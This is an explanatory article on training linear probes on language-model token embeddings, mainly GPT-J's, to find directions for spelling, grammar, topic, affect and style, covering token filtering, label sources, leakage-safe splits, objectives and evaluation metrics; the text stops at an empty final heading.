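# Linear probes on language-model token embeddings: finding directions for spelling, grammar, topic, affect and style

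## Token embeddings, linear probes and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Because neural networks compute with numbers, the model first replaces each piece with a vector, a list of numbers it learned during training. Researchers use linear probing to find out what these vectors contain. They label a set of vectors, for example by whether each belongs to a verb, and train a very simple classifier on the labels. They then check how well the classifier does on vectors outside its training set and which direction its weights point. The vectors of the vocabulary itself are the simplest to probe because each vocabulary entry has exactly one, which stays the same whatever the surrounding text.

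### From text to vectors

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments. The vocabulary of GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, includes the words " elbow" and " peace" and the fragments "han" and "neg". A leading space is part of the token, so " dog" and "dog" are different tokens. A word that isn't in the vocabulary is split into several tokens, so no single vocabulary vector represents it.

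Each token has an index, and the index selects a row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding. If E is the matrix and x is the token's index, the embedding is simply E with subscript x: the model copies out a row and computes nothing. *GPT-J 6B*, the model's documentation page, gives the dimensions of the table. The model has 28 layers and about 6 billion parameters, its vectors have 4,096 coordinates each, and it uses the same 50,257 tokens as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The embedding matrix therefore holds about 206 million numbers, some 3.4% of the whole model. (The released matrix has 50,400 rows. Anyone who loads it for a probe should discard the 143 that the tokenizer never uses.)

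GPT-J is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it makes a good running example because its weights are public and several people have examined its embeddings closely. A probe on token embeddings needs only the model's embedding matrix. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's matrix when this work on GPT-J took place, so outsiders could not run the same probes on GPT-3.

What happens after the lookup matters for everything that a probe can find. The token embeddings form the first hidden states, h⁰, and each layer then adds an update. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) writes the step as

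hⁱ⁺¹ = hⁱ + Fⁱ(hⁱ)

where Fⁱ is the computation of layer i. Part of that computation, known as attention, moves information between positions in the text, and so a hidden state comes to depend on the words before it. Take the token " bank". Its embedding is the same 4,096 numbers in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans. After a few layers the hidden states at the two positions differ, because the layers have mixed in the context. A probe on the embedding matrix sees only the first stage, which holds what the model associates with the string before it has read anything else.

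### The second matrix

The model has a second table at its output end, called the output matrix or unembedding matrix, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model computes the dot product of the final hidden state with each of these vectors, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities.

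Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended this, usually called weight tying, after finding that it improved the predictions of recurrent language models, an older kind of network. It also saves memory. GPT-2 ties its weights, and Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints the two identical 50,257-by-768 matrices from one version of the model. GPT-J keeps two separate matrices. Among newer models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and the larger ones are untied.

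Weight tying affects what a probe measures. *onóna* (2026) notes that each row in a tied model receives training signals from both its input and output roles, and that the two do not have equal influence. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied matrix and measured how well the vectors for the same token aligned afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The untied output matrix scored 0.719 and the untied input matrix 0.525. The two versions had also trained on different editions of the same dataset, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. A direction found in GPT-2's tied embeddings may therefore reflect when a token is likely to come next as much as how later layers use it. GPT-J's input rows serve only as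 input.

In an untied model, a direction found in one embedding matrix cannot be used directly in the other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular in such models. Lopardo and colleagues found the same, but saw moderate agreement (0.574 for OLMo-1B) after applying a linear map. The two matrices contain overlapping information in different coordinates.

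### The probe and its geometry

A linear probe takes a vector x, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, known as the bias. For GPT-J, that means 4,096 weights and one bias. The probe classifies the token as having the property if the result is positive and as lacking it if the result is negative. The same formula can also predict quantities. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an online exercise on the structure of embeddings, fits a linear regression that very cleanly recovers the number of characters in a token.

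The weight vector w has as many coordinates as x, so it is also a vector in the embedding space. Moving a token's vector along w changes the score as fast as possible, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. GPT-J's space has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w, so the probe reduces 4,096 dimensions to one, the position along w. This is why w can be read as a direction for the property. The further along w a token's vector lies, the more it is like the positive examples.

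The bias sets how far along w a token must lie for the probe to accept it. The points with w·x = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to w (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). The bias shifts this surface along w by −b/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the boundary lies where w·x = −b. A negative bias moves the boundary in the direction of w, so a token needs a certain amount of the property before the probe accepts it. In a post on GPT-J's spelling, MW and JB describe the shift as b units, which is correct only when w has length 1. Their probe vectors are far longer. The one for the letter X, among the shortest they trained, has length 86.95, so a bias of −10 would move its boundary by only about 0.115.

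Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged. The length of w therefore matters only in relation to b, and comparisons between a probe and a token usually ignore it. The standard measure for this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

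In an invented example, embeddings have two coordinates, and a probe for "is a verb" has w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 units from the origin.

| Token | Embedding | w·x + b | Classified as a verb | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " swim" | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 − 10 = 14 | yes | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| " salt" | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 − 10 = −10 | no | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |
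| " go" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 − 10 = −5 | no | 5 / (5 × 1) = 1 |

The first two rows are as expected. In the third, " go" points exactly along w, but the probe still classifies it as negative because the vector is too short to reach the boundary. Cosine similarity can disagree with the probe because it measures only the angle, while the probe's score also depends on the vector's length and the bias. How often they disagree in a real model depends on how its embeddings are distributed.

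### How GPT-J's embeddings lie

MW and JB found that GPT-J's mean embedding, the average of all 50,257 rows, is 1.7158 from the origin. The tokens are on average 1.0028 from that mean, with a minimum of 0.0617 and a maximum of 1.3086. *Mapping the semantic void II* reports that 95% of them lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the mean. Most tokens therefore lie in a thin shell centred well away from the origin.

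*Mapping the semantic void*, the earlier post in the same series, reports that nearly all token embeddings have a length of about 2, with extremes of 1.74 and 2.24. This is consistent with the length of √(1.7158² + 1.0028²), or about 1.99, that an embedding would have if the mean and the token's deviation from it were at right angles. About three quarters of the squared length of a typical GPT-J embedding would then come from the mean, which every token shares, and only a quarter from the token's deviation.

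The thin shell looks more remarkable than it is. As commenters on the first post pointed out, vectors drawn from an ordinary bell-shaped distribution in thousands of dimensions lie at nearly equal distances from any reference point one cares to choose. The offset from the origin is the part with practical consequences. One can write any embedding as the mean m plus a deviation, and the score then splits in two:

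w·x + b = (w·m + b) + w·(x − m)

The first bracket is the same for all tokens, so training can set b to cancel the mean's contribution. The probe then in effect classifies tokens by their deviations from the mean. Cosine similarity has no such constant, so the shared mean can make the raw cosine between two unrelated tokens high. The disagreement in the third row of the table should be rare in GPT-J. Its embeddings vary little in length, so ranking tokens by their cosine with w gives much the same order as ranking them by score.

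About 1,000 tokens lie well inside the shell. Those closest to the mean include odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT-J and GPT-3 often failed to repeat when asked. The usual explanation is that these strings almost never occurred in the training data, so training barely moved their vectors from their random starting points. These vectors therefore give a probe little information about the tokens.

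### Where the idea came from

The idea that directions between word vectors carry meaning became well known in 2013 through Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. The paper examined differences between word vectors taken from the input weights of a recurrent language model, the counterpart of today's embedding matrix. The difference between "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between "car" and "cars", and the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". The paper tested this on 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "good is to better as rough is to …" by adding the offset between the first two words to the third and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The best vectors answered 39.6% correctly, where guessing would have scored a small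 fraction of a percent. Accuracy was much higher on verbs (62.2%) than on adjectives (23.9%).

Word2vec, a much faster way of learning such vectors, made the arithmetic famous. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) aimed to preserve these regularities. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), which trained vectors to predict nearby words, reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". Large language models retain a weaker form of this structure. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* averaged the difference between countries and their capitals in a language model's embeddings and found that this vector explained 18.58% of the variance in pairs left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. Pure word2vec arithmetic would require close to 100%.

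Analogies need matched pairs of words, and many properties do not come in pairs. Classifiers trained on labelled examples do not need pairs, and they come from a different line of work. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on each layer of image-recognition networks and named them probes. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, since a probe measures the network without altering it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, probe error fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the last layer they measured.

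That result is puzzling because a later layer is computed entirely from an earlier one, so it cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio's explanation, which also applies to token embeddings, is that the information becomes easier for a simple classifier to use with depth. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as hexadecimal code, where only the photograph would help a person in the savannah recognize the lion.

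### Readable, and read by the model

Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix, so a lookup table could recover any fact about its string, such as its first letter or part of speech, without error. Showing only that the information is present is therefore nearly uninformative. A more useful test is whether a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, fitted on some tokens, predicts the property for others. A good score on these held-out tokens means that the embedding matrix arranges the vocabulary along that property, beyond the examples used for fitting.

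A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe found, because the probe is trained separately and would score the same if no layer used it. There is some reason to expect the model to use the direction, since the neurons and attention heads in each layer begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's coordinates, much as a probe does. But when one reader of *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* removed the token-length direction from a small model's embeddings, the model placed its line breaks almost as before. The model could also use a property that no single weighted sum recovers, because its layers apply non-linear steps as well. To find out what the model does with a direction, a researcher has to change the embedding along it and observe the output.

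## Choosing the tokens, the labels and the held-out set

Before training a probe, a researcher must choose which tokens to include, what label to give each one and which tokens to hold out for the test. These choices can greatly change the result. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to spell out GPT-2's tokens from their embeddings, and its score fell by half when they removed close relatives of the test words from the training data.

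### Which tokens to keep

A language model's vocabulary includes many strings that are not words, such as digits, punctuation marks, scraps of code and parts of characters from other scripts. These have no sensible label for most properties, so MW and JB kept only the GPT-J tokens that consist entirely of English letters, in upper or lower case, with or without a leading space. That left 46,893 of the 50,257 tokens, or 93%. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022), the study MW and JB were following up, had applied the same rule.

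Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, used a much stricter filter, keeping only entirely lowercase tokens with a leading space and at least five letters. This left 19,724 of LLaMA3-8B's 128,256 tokens (15%), and between 12% and 19% of the tokens in their other three models. The five-letter minimum suits their experiment because they trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters.

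The table applies both rules to some tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary.

| Token | Letters only, optional leading space | Lowercase, leading space, at least five letters |
|---|---|---|
| " peace" | kept | kept |
| " car" | kept | dropped (three letters) |
| " Meg" | kept | dropped (capital, three letters) |
| "han" | kept | dropped (no leading space, three letters) |
| " newcom" | kept | kept |
| " davidjl" | kept | kept |
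| "?????-?????-" | dropped | dropped |

With the first filter, a high score means that the property is readable across nearly all the alphabetic strings in the vocabulary, including names, capitalised words and fragments from the middle of words. With the second, it means only that the property is readable for longer lowercase strings at the start of a word. However, a probe cannot exploit capitalisation or the leading space, because the second filter makes them the same for every token. That filter also removes names, which would be a serious loss for a topic probe, and most of the very common English words, which are short. Scores from the two filters aren't directly comparable, even for the same model and the same kind of probe.

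Neither filter removes word fragments. Hiraoka and Inui point out that "somew" and "immedi" pass theirs. Fragments do little harm to a spelling probe, because "immedi" has a first letter just as "immediate" does. A probe for part of speech or affect needs another rule, for example that the string must be a dictionary word.

### Undertrained tokens

The string " davidjl" in the table passes both filters although, like " SolidGoldMagikarp", it probably almost never occurred in GPT-J's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained, and people who work with these models often call them glitch tokens. They exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller collection of text. A username or a piece of web-shop code can be frequent enough in that collection to get its own token but rarely appear in the training data.

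GPT-J has many under-trained tokens because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested the 999 GPT-J tokens that looked most suspicious and confirmed 200 as under-trained. The same test confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and only 10 in GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers built the tokenizer and the model from the same dataset.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists the 50 GPT-J tokens nearest to the mean embedding. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is fifth, 0.0628 from the mean, while a typical token is about 1 away. The GPT-J filter keeps 33 of the 50 because they consist only of letters. The stricter filter would keep only " davidjl".

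These tokens are worth dropping because their vectors nearly coincide while their labels differ, as with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "PsyNetMessage" in a first-letter probe. They add noise to the training data, and in the test they add errors unrelated to how the model represents spelling. The effect on an overall score is small, since 200 tokens are about 0.4% of the 46,893. It can be larger in a small class, or when a researcher subtracts the mean and rescales every vector to length 1. The rescaling multiplies a leftover deviation of 0.063 by about 16, which gives it the same weight as the deviation of a well-trained word.

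Distance from the mean does not reliably identify these tokens in other models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported the opposite pattern in GPT2-xl. Its glitch tokens are among the farthest from the mean, at about 3.33 compared with an average of 1.84, and the nearest tokens are common words such as " It" and " That". In GPT2-small, most of the nearest tokens are glitch tokens, but "inventoryQuantity", which is on their list of anomalous tokens, is among the farthest.

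Land and Bartolo's method is more general. When a model has a separate input matrix, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors, since the vector of a token that never occurs stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. (GPT-J's glitch vectors are only somewhat short, about 1.7 against a typical 2.) When the model uses one matrix for input and output, they average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and rank the others by cosine distance from that average. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates, and count a token as under-trained if the model assigns it a probability below 1%. For one model, OLMo v1.7, they also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist.

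### Where the labels come from

Spelling is the easiest property to label because the token's string determines the label. The researcher only has to decide whether to ignore the leading space and whether to treat capital and lowercase letters as the same. Kaushal and Mahowald tried both ways of handling capitals, counting both "Cat" and "cat" as containing the letter c in one version and only "cat" in the other.

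Labels for part of speech can come from a tagged corpus, a collection of sentences with a grammatical tag on each word. Each token gets the tag its word has most often. If "run" occurs 700 times as a verb and 300 times as a noun, its label is "verb", which is wrong for 30% of the uses that shaped the embedding. Requiring that one tag cover, say, 90% of a word's occurrences gives cleaner labels but removes many common words. Kaushal and Mahowald used a quicker method for some of their experiments. They stripped the leading space from each token and ran spaCy, a standard software library for tagging text, on the bare string. For "Jane", spaCy returns the tag for a proper noun and the category "person". The weakness of this method is that a tagger normally relies on the surrounding sentence, and here it has none.

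Researchers can take topic labels from subject dictionaries, such as a list of medical terms, or from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. WordNet assigns each set of nouns to a broad category such as animal, food or artifact. It also links each set to more general ones, from "dog" to "canine" and eventually "animal", so a researcher can choose how broad to make a topic.

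Labels for affect come from rating norms, which are lists of words with average human ratings. Most norms cover valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much control it conveys). *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) has been the standard English set for some years, and it extended an older list of 1,034 words. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so the list includes "dog" but not "dogs". On its scale of 1 to 9, *happiness* and *vacation* have valence ratings of about 8.5, and *rapist* has 1.3, according to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024). The least arousing words include *grain* and *dull*, and the most arousing include *gun* and *insanity*.

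The instructions for this survey, reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), told participants to rate how they felt while reading each word. The ratings therefore measure readers' reactions, and a word such as "funeral" might score low even if no writer used it to complain. The instructions also defined 1 as happy and 9 as unhappy, but the researchers later reversed the scores, as *Emosaic* (2020) explains. In the published list 9 is the happy end, so anyone who relies on the original instructions will read the direction of a probe trained on these ratings backwards.

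The largest alternative is the NRC VAD lexicon by Saif Mohammad of Canada's National Research Council. Mohammad (2018), *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, describes the first version, which covers about 20,000 words. Its raters compared words with one another instead of placing each on a scale, which avoids differences in how people use a scale. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) added about 25,000 words and more than 10,000 phrases, with scores from −1 to 1. The current release is version 2.1, of March 2025, and its licence allows only research and educational use. A probe can use only the entries that are single tokens, which rules out most of the phrases.

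A language model could supply the missing labels. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* did this for phrases with ChatGPT-4o, after using the ratings by Warriner and colleagues to choose the best instructions. However, a probe trained on such labels partly measures whether one language model's vectors agree with another's labels, so a good score would be weaker evidence about human reactions than the same score on human ratings.

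### Fragments and words with several senses

All these word lists describe words, but a token is only a string that may match one. The token "ill" without a leading space is spelled like the unpleasant adjective, but it usually continues a longer word or follows a line break or quotation mark, and its vector reflects those uses. Matching strings without regard to the space would still label it as unpleasant.

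Restricting the set to tokens with a leading space removes most but not all such cases. Kaushal and Mahowald show that GPT's tokenizer splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". The token " diction" is a real noun meaning "manner of speaking" and passes every filter described here, but some of its training came from texts about reference books. A model can also treat a fragment much like the word it belongs to. Rumbelow and Watkins found that ChatGPT, asked to repeat the fragments "ignty" and "ysics", answered "sovereignty" and "physics". If the embeddings encode such links, a probe might classify "ignty" as a noun, while a tagger that works on words has no good basis for labelling it. For this reason, Kaushal and Mahowald built their own taggers for fragments.

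Words with several senses cause another kind of error. WordNet lists "turkey" as a bird, a meat and a country, and a lookup that ignores capitals and takes the first sense will label the token " Turkey" as a bird. Even a careful lookup assigns only one sense to " seal" or " bank", while the token's single embedding vector was trained on all of its senses. Rating norms have the same weakness, since participants saw each word alone and presumably rated the first meaning that came to mind.

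One remedy is to drop words whose senses have different labels. The NRC Word–Emotion Association Lexicon makes this possible for emotion because it annotates senses separately. *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, Mohammad's catalogue of his word lists, reports that it covers 14,182 words and about 25,000 senses. A researcher could keep only words that are positive in every sense or negative in every sense. This would make the labels cleaner but the task easier, so the score would apply to unambiguous words and would probably overstate how well the probe does on the rest.

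Wrong labels matter most in the held-out set, because they limit the score a probe can reach. If 5% of the held-out labels are wrong, a probe that classifies every token correctly will have a measured accuracy of only 95%.

### Keeping variants of a word together

A random split does not ensure that the held-out words are new to the probe, because "dog", " dog" and " Dog" are separate tokens in GPT-J, and the plural adds more. These tokens tend to have similar vectors, and they share a first letter, a topic and roughly the same valence. If " dog" is in the training set and " Dog" is in the test set, the probe can label " Dog" correctly from what it learned about that one word, which is leakage.

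Itzhak and Levy measured how much a probe's test score can depend on similar tokens in its training data. They trained a probe on 32,000 tokens to spell each token letter by letter from its embedding, then tested it on 1,000 other tokens chosen at random. It spelled 32.9% of GPT2-Medium's test tokens exactly right. The score fell to 17.9% when they retrained the probe without the 20 tokens most similar to each test token by cosine similarity. It fell to 16.5% when they also removed every training token that shared a lemma with a test token. With only whole words from RoBERTa-Base, a model trained to fill in missing words, the score dropped from 43.0% to 9.9%. Random vectors scored zero throughout, so even the lowest scores reflect information about spelling in the embeddings. The drop may be smaller for a linear probe, because their probe was a small neural network that could exploit resemblances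 in more complicated ways.

The first filter had nearly all the effect, which suggests that a token's nearest neighbours often include other forms of the same word. Removing all neighbours is severe but harmless for spelling. For topic or affect it would be a mistake, since the hypothesis under test is that words of the same topic lie near one another. Removing the neighbours of " dog" would take out " cat" and " puppy", and much of the evidence that the embeddings encode animals. The lemma filter is better there because it removes other forms of a word but keeps its neighbours in meaning.

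Kaushal and Mahowald used the lemma in a simpler way. For each letter, they assembled equal numbers of tokens with and without it and split them roughly 80/20 into training and test sets, keeping all tokens of the same lemma in the same set. In practice this means removing the leading space, lowercasing the string, looking up its dictionary form, and then randomly splitting the list of lemmas instead of the list of tokens. "dog", " dog", " Dog" and " dogs" all become "dog" and stay together. The researchers repeated the procedure for five splits and averaged the results. Repeating it also shows how much the score depends on the split.

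Splitting by lemma can still put related words on opposite sides of the split if they have their own dictionary entries, such as "happy", "happily" and "unhappiness". A fragment such as "immedi" has no dictionary form, and an automatic lookup will usually leave it unchanged, separate from "immediate". Grouping tokens by word family, or by their first few letters, would be stricter. Lemmas are also hard to define across many languages at once, and Kaushal and Mahowald dropped the condition for their multilingual model. Their scores for Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari script may therefore include some leakage that the English ones do not.

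Other studies have used looser splits. Hiraoka and Inui divided their tokens at random, 90 to 10, in ten rounds. Their filter had already removed variants in capitalisation and spacing, but a singular and its plural could still land on opposite sides of the split. Such leakage raises scores, so it does not explain their main finding that embeddings encode the later letters poorly. MW and JB calculated F1 scores for their GPT-J probes over all 46,893 tokens, including any the probes trained on. These scores are good evidence that the directions fit the vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they generalise to unseen words.

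### Matching the classes

Even with clean labels and a careful split, a probe can score well by detecting some difference between the two classes other than the intended property. Capitalisation, a leading space and the number of letters are the obvious candidates, because MW and JB found that linear probes can detect all three from GPT-J's embeddings. A probe for place names trained on " Paris" and " Madrid" against " table" and " green" could score very well by detecting capital letters.

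Frequency is less visible but at least as important. Land and Bartolo had access to OLMo v1.7's training data, so they could compare each token's embedding with how often the token occurred. Their measures for finding under-trained tokens, including the length of the input vector, correlated strongly with frequency over ten orders of magnitude, far beyond the range of the rare tokens they were looking for. If the pleasant words in a list are more common than the unpleasant ones, a valence probe can use frequency to separate them.

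The remedy is to pair each positive token with a negative one that has the same capitalisation, the same number of letters, the same presence or absence of a leading space, and a similar frequency, for instance within a factor of two. The researcher drops positives that have no match. To check the matching, one can train a classifier on those four features alone. If it still separates the classes, the matching has failed.

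Token frequencies should come from the model's training text or something close to it. GPT-J was trained on a public collection called the Pile, so counts from a sample of it will do. A token's index is an unreliable substitute. The tokenizer assigned low numbers to strings it merged early, which were mostly frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, but not necessarily in the model's training text. For example, the glitch token " davidjl" has index 23,282, in the first half of the vocabulary.

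Matching positive and negative examples on one feature can leave another that predicts the label. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe to detect whether one GPT-J token is contained in another, as "ome" is in "some". For each positive pair they drew a negative pair of exactly the same length, so that the probe could not use length. A probe on random vectors still reached an F1 score of 70, where guessing would give about 50. Some strings, such as "en", occur inside many words and others, such as "emies", inside very few, so the probe could learn which strings are common parts without learning anything about the pair. Their probe on the real embeddings scored 86.56, which should be compared with 70 rather than 50.

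Sometimes an unwanted feature is correlated with the property being probed. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12% of American English words contain the letter y, but 85% of adverbs do. A probe for "contains y" can therefore do well by recognising adverbs. Also matching the classes on part of speech would reduce this problem, but each extra condition leaves fewer tokens, and few adverbs lack a y.

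## Training a probe and checking its score

Training a probe means finding the weights w and the bias b that make w·x + b agree with the labels. An objective measures the disagreement as a single number, which training minimizes. The choice of objective changes the direction of w, sometimes by a lot. Checking the probe takes as much care as training it, because a probe can reach a high score on embeddings that contain no information about the labels.

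### Objectives for classes and for ratings

For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is logistic regression. It converts each score z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and large positive scores approach 1. If yᵢ is the label of token i (1 or 0) and pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) is the probe's probability, training on N tokens minimises

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

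The sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. For a token that begins with S, a first-letter probe adds 0.105 to the sum if it gives S a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gives 0.1. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the length of the weight vector w, and α sets its strength. Without the penalty, a probe that already separates its training tokens could keep lowering the sum forever by lengthening w. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe for grammatical sentences with this objective and chose α using a development set of examples they had kept out of training for that purpose.

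For numerical labels, such as the number of characters in a token or a valence rating, ridge regression minimises the squared error with the same penalty:

(1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

The token-length direction in *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* came from plain linear regression, which is the case α = 0.

A researcher can also skip training and use the class-mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, which is the average embedding of the positive tokens minus the average of the negative ones. It needs no α, and the mean embedding that all tokens share cancels in the subtraction. Classifying with it requires only a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two class means.

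These methods are closely related. Ridge regression has an exact solution,

w = (C + αI)⁻¹ c

where C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings (how each pair of coordinates varies together), I is the identity matrix and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. When the labels are 0 and 1 and a share π of them are 1, c equals π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). Ridge regression therefore starts from the class-mean difference and corrects it for correlations between coordinates. A large α swamps C and removes the correction. Logistic regression behaves in the same way: as α grows, its weight vector shrinks and turns towards the class-mean difference. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and varied equally, ridge regression would give the direction of the class-mean difference at every α.

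Correlated features make the directions differ. In an invented example, an embedding has one coordinate for pleasantness and one for frequency, each either 1 or −1. Of 100 pleasant words, 80 are common and 20 are rare, and these counts are reversed for 100 unpleasant words. The mean embedding is (1, 0.6) for pleasant words and (−1, −0.6) for unpleasant words.

| Method | Direction | Angle from the pleasantness axis |
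|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | (2, 1.2) | 31° |
| Ridge regression, α = 1 | (0.225, 0.082) | 20° |
| Regression, α = 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0° |

The class-mean difference includes frequency because the pleasant words in this list happen to be common. Unpenalised regression gives frequency no weight because frequency adds no information once the pleasantness coordinate is known. Real embeddings have no coordinate that measures only pleasantness, so regression will usually give frequency some weight too. Matching the classes on frequency beforehand is therefore safer.

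Regression can give a large weight to a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes. Suppose the class means differ only in the first coordinate, and the two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The regression direction is then proportional to (1, −0.6), because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. The class-mean difference lies along the first coordinate alone, so it describes how the classes differ but separates them less well.

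The mean embedding can also distort w. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean training vector from every probe input, and for numerical labels they also subtracted the mean label. They did this because b alone cannot fit a large mean label in a limited number of training steps, so the weights help fit it, which gives w a component along the mean vector. A regression predicting token length from GPT-J's embeddings would be vulnerable to this, because their mean lies 1.7 from the origin.

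### What a score measures

MW and JB counted the first letters of GPT-J's 46,893 alphabetic tokens. S is the most common, with 4,266 tokens. A probe for whether a token starts with S can therefore be 90.9% accurate by always answering "no", without having learned anything about spelling.

Precision and recall expose it. Precision is the share of accepted tokens that really begin with S, and recall is the share of S tokens that the probe accepts. F1 combines them:

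F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of correctly accepted tokens, divided by the sum of the number accepted and the number that should have been accepted. The last row of the table describes an invented probe.

| Rule | Tokens accepted | Of these, S tokens | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90.9% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
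| Always "yes" | 46,893 | 4,266 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 100% | 16.7 |
| Invented probe | 4,500 | 3,900 | 97.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 89.0 |

The invented probe's accuracy is only seven points higher than that of a rule that rejects everything, but its F1 is 89 points higher.

Changing b trades precision against recall. When MW and JB ranked all the tokens by cosine similarity with their probe vector for S, the top 2,132 all began with S. A threshold just below them would give a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. Training gave all 26 of their first-letter probes a negative bias, which they attribute to the scarcity of positive examples. The mean embedding that all tokens share may also contribute, because b has to cancel the amount it adds to every score.

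F1 depends on the proportion of positives, so scores from different test sets are hard to compare. A probe that accepts 90% of the positives and wrongly accepts 10% of the negatives has an F1 of 90 on a test set with equal classes. On GPT-J's whole alphabetic vocabulary, the same probe's F1 for S would be 62, because 10% of the 42,627 other tokens is about 4,263, almost as many as all the S tokens. Its F1 for X, which begins only 78 tokens, would be about 3. Kaushal and Mahowald's scores come from balanced sets, so they are not directly comparable with those of MW and JB, which come from the whole alphabetic vocabulary, the harder test for rare letters.

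ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on the class proportions. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly accepted at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A rule that always answers "no" gives every token the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Wang, Qiu and colleagues used AUC for their grammar probe because accuracy is misleading when the positive rate is far from 50%, and because they had no natural threshold for the sentence probabilities they compared it with.

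AUC can make a probe for a rare property look better than it is. An AUC of 0.99 for X would mean that on average 1% of the other 46,815 tokens, or 468, score higher than an X token. That is six times the number of X tokens, so the probe's top 100 might contain hardly any X tokens. Reporting both AUC and F1 is useful for rare classes.

For numerical labels, the usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average label. A perfect probe gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. R² can be negative on held-out tokens if the probe does worse than the constant guess.

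### Fitting labels that mean nothing

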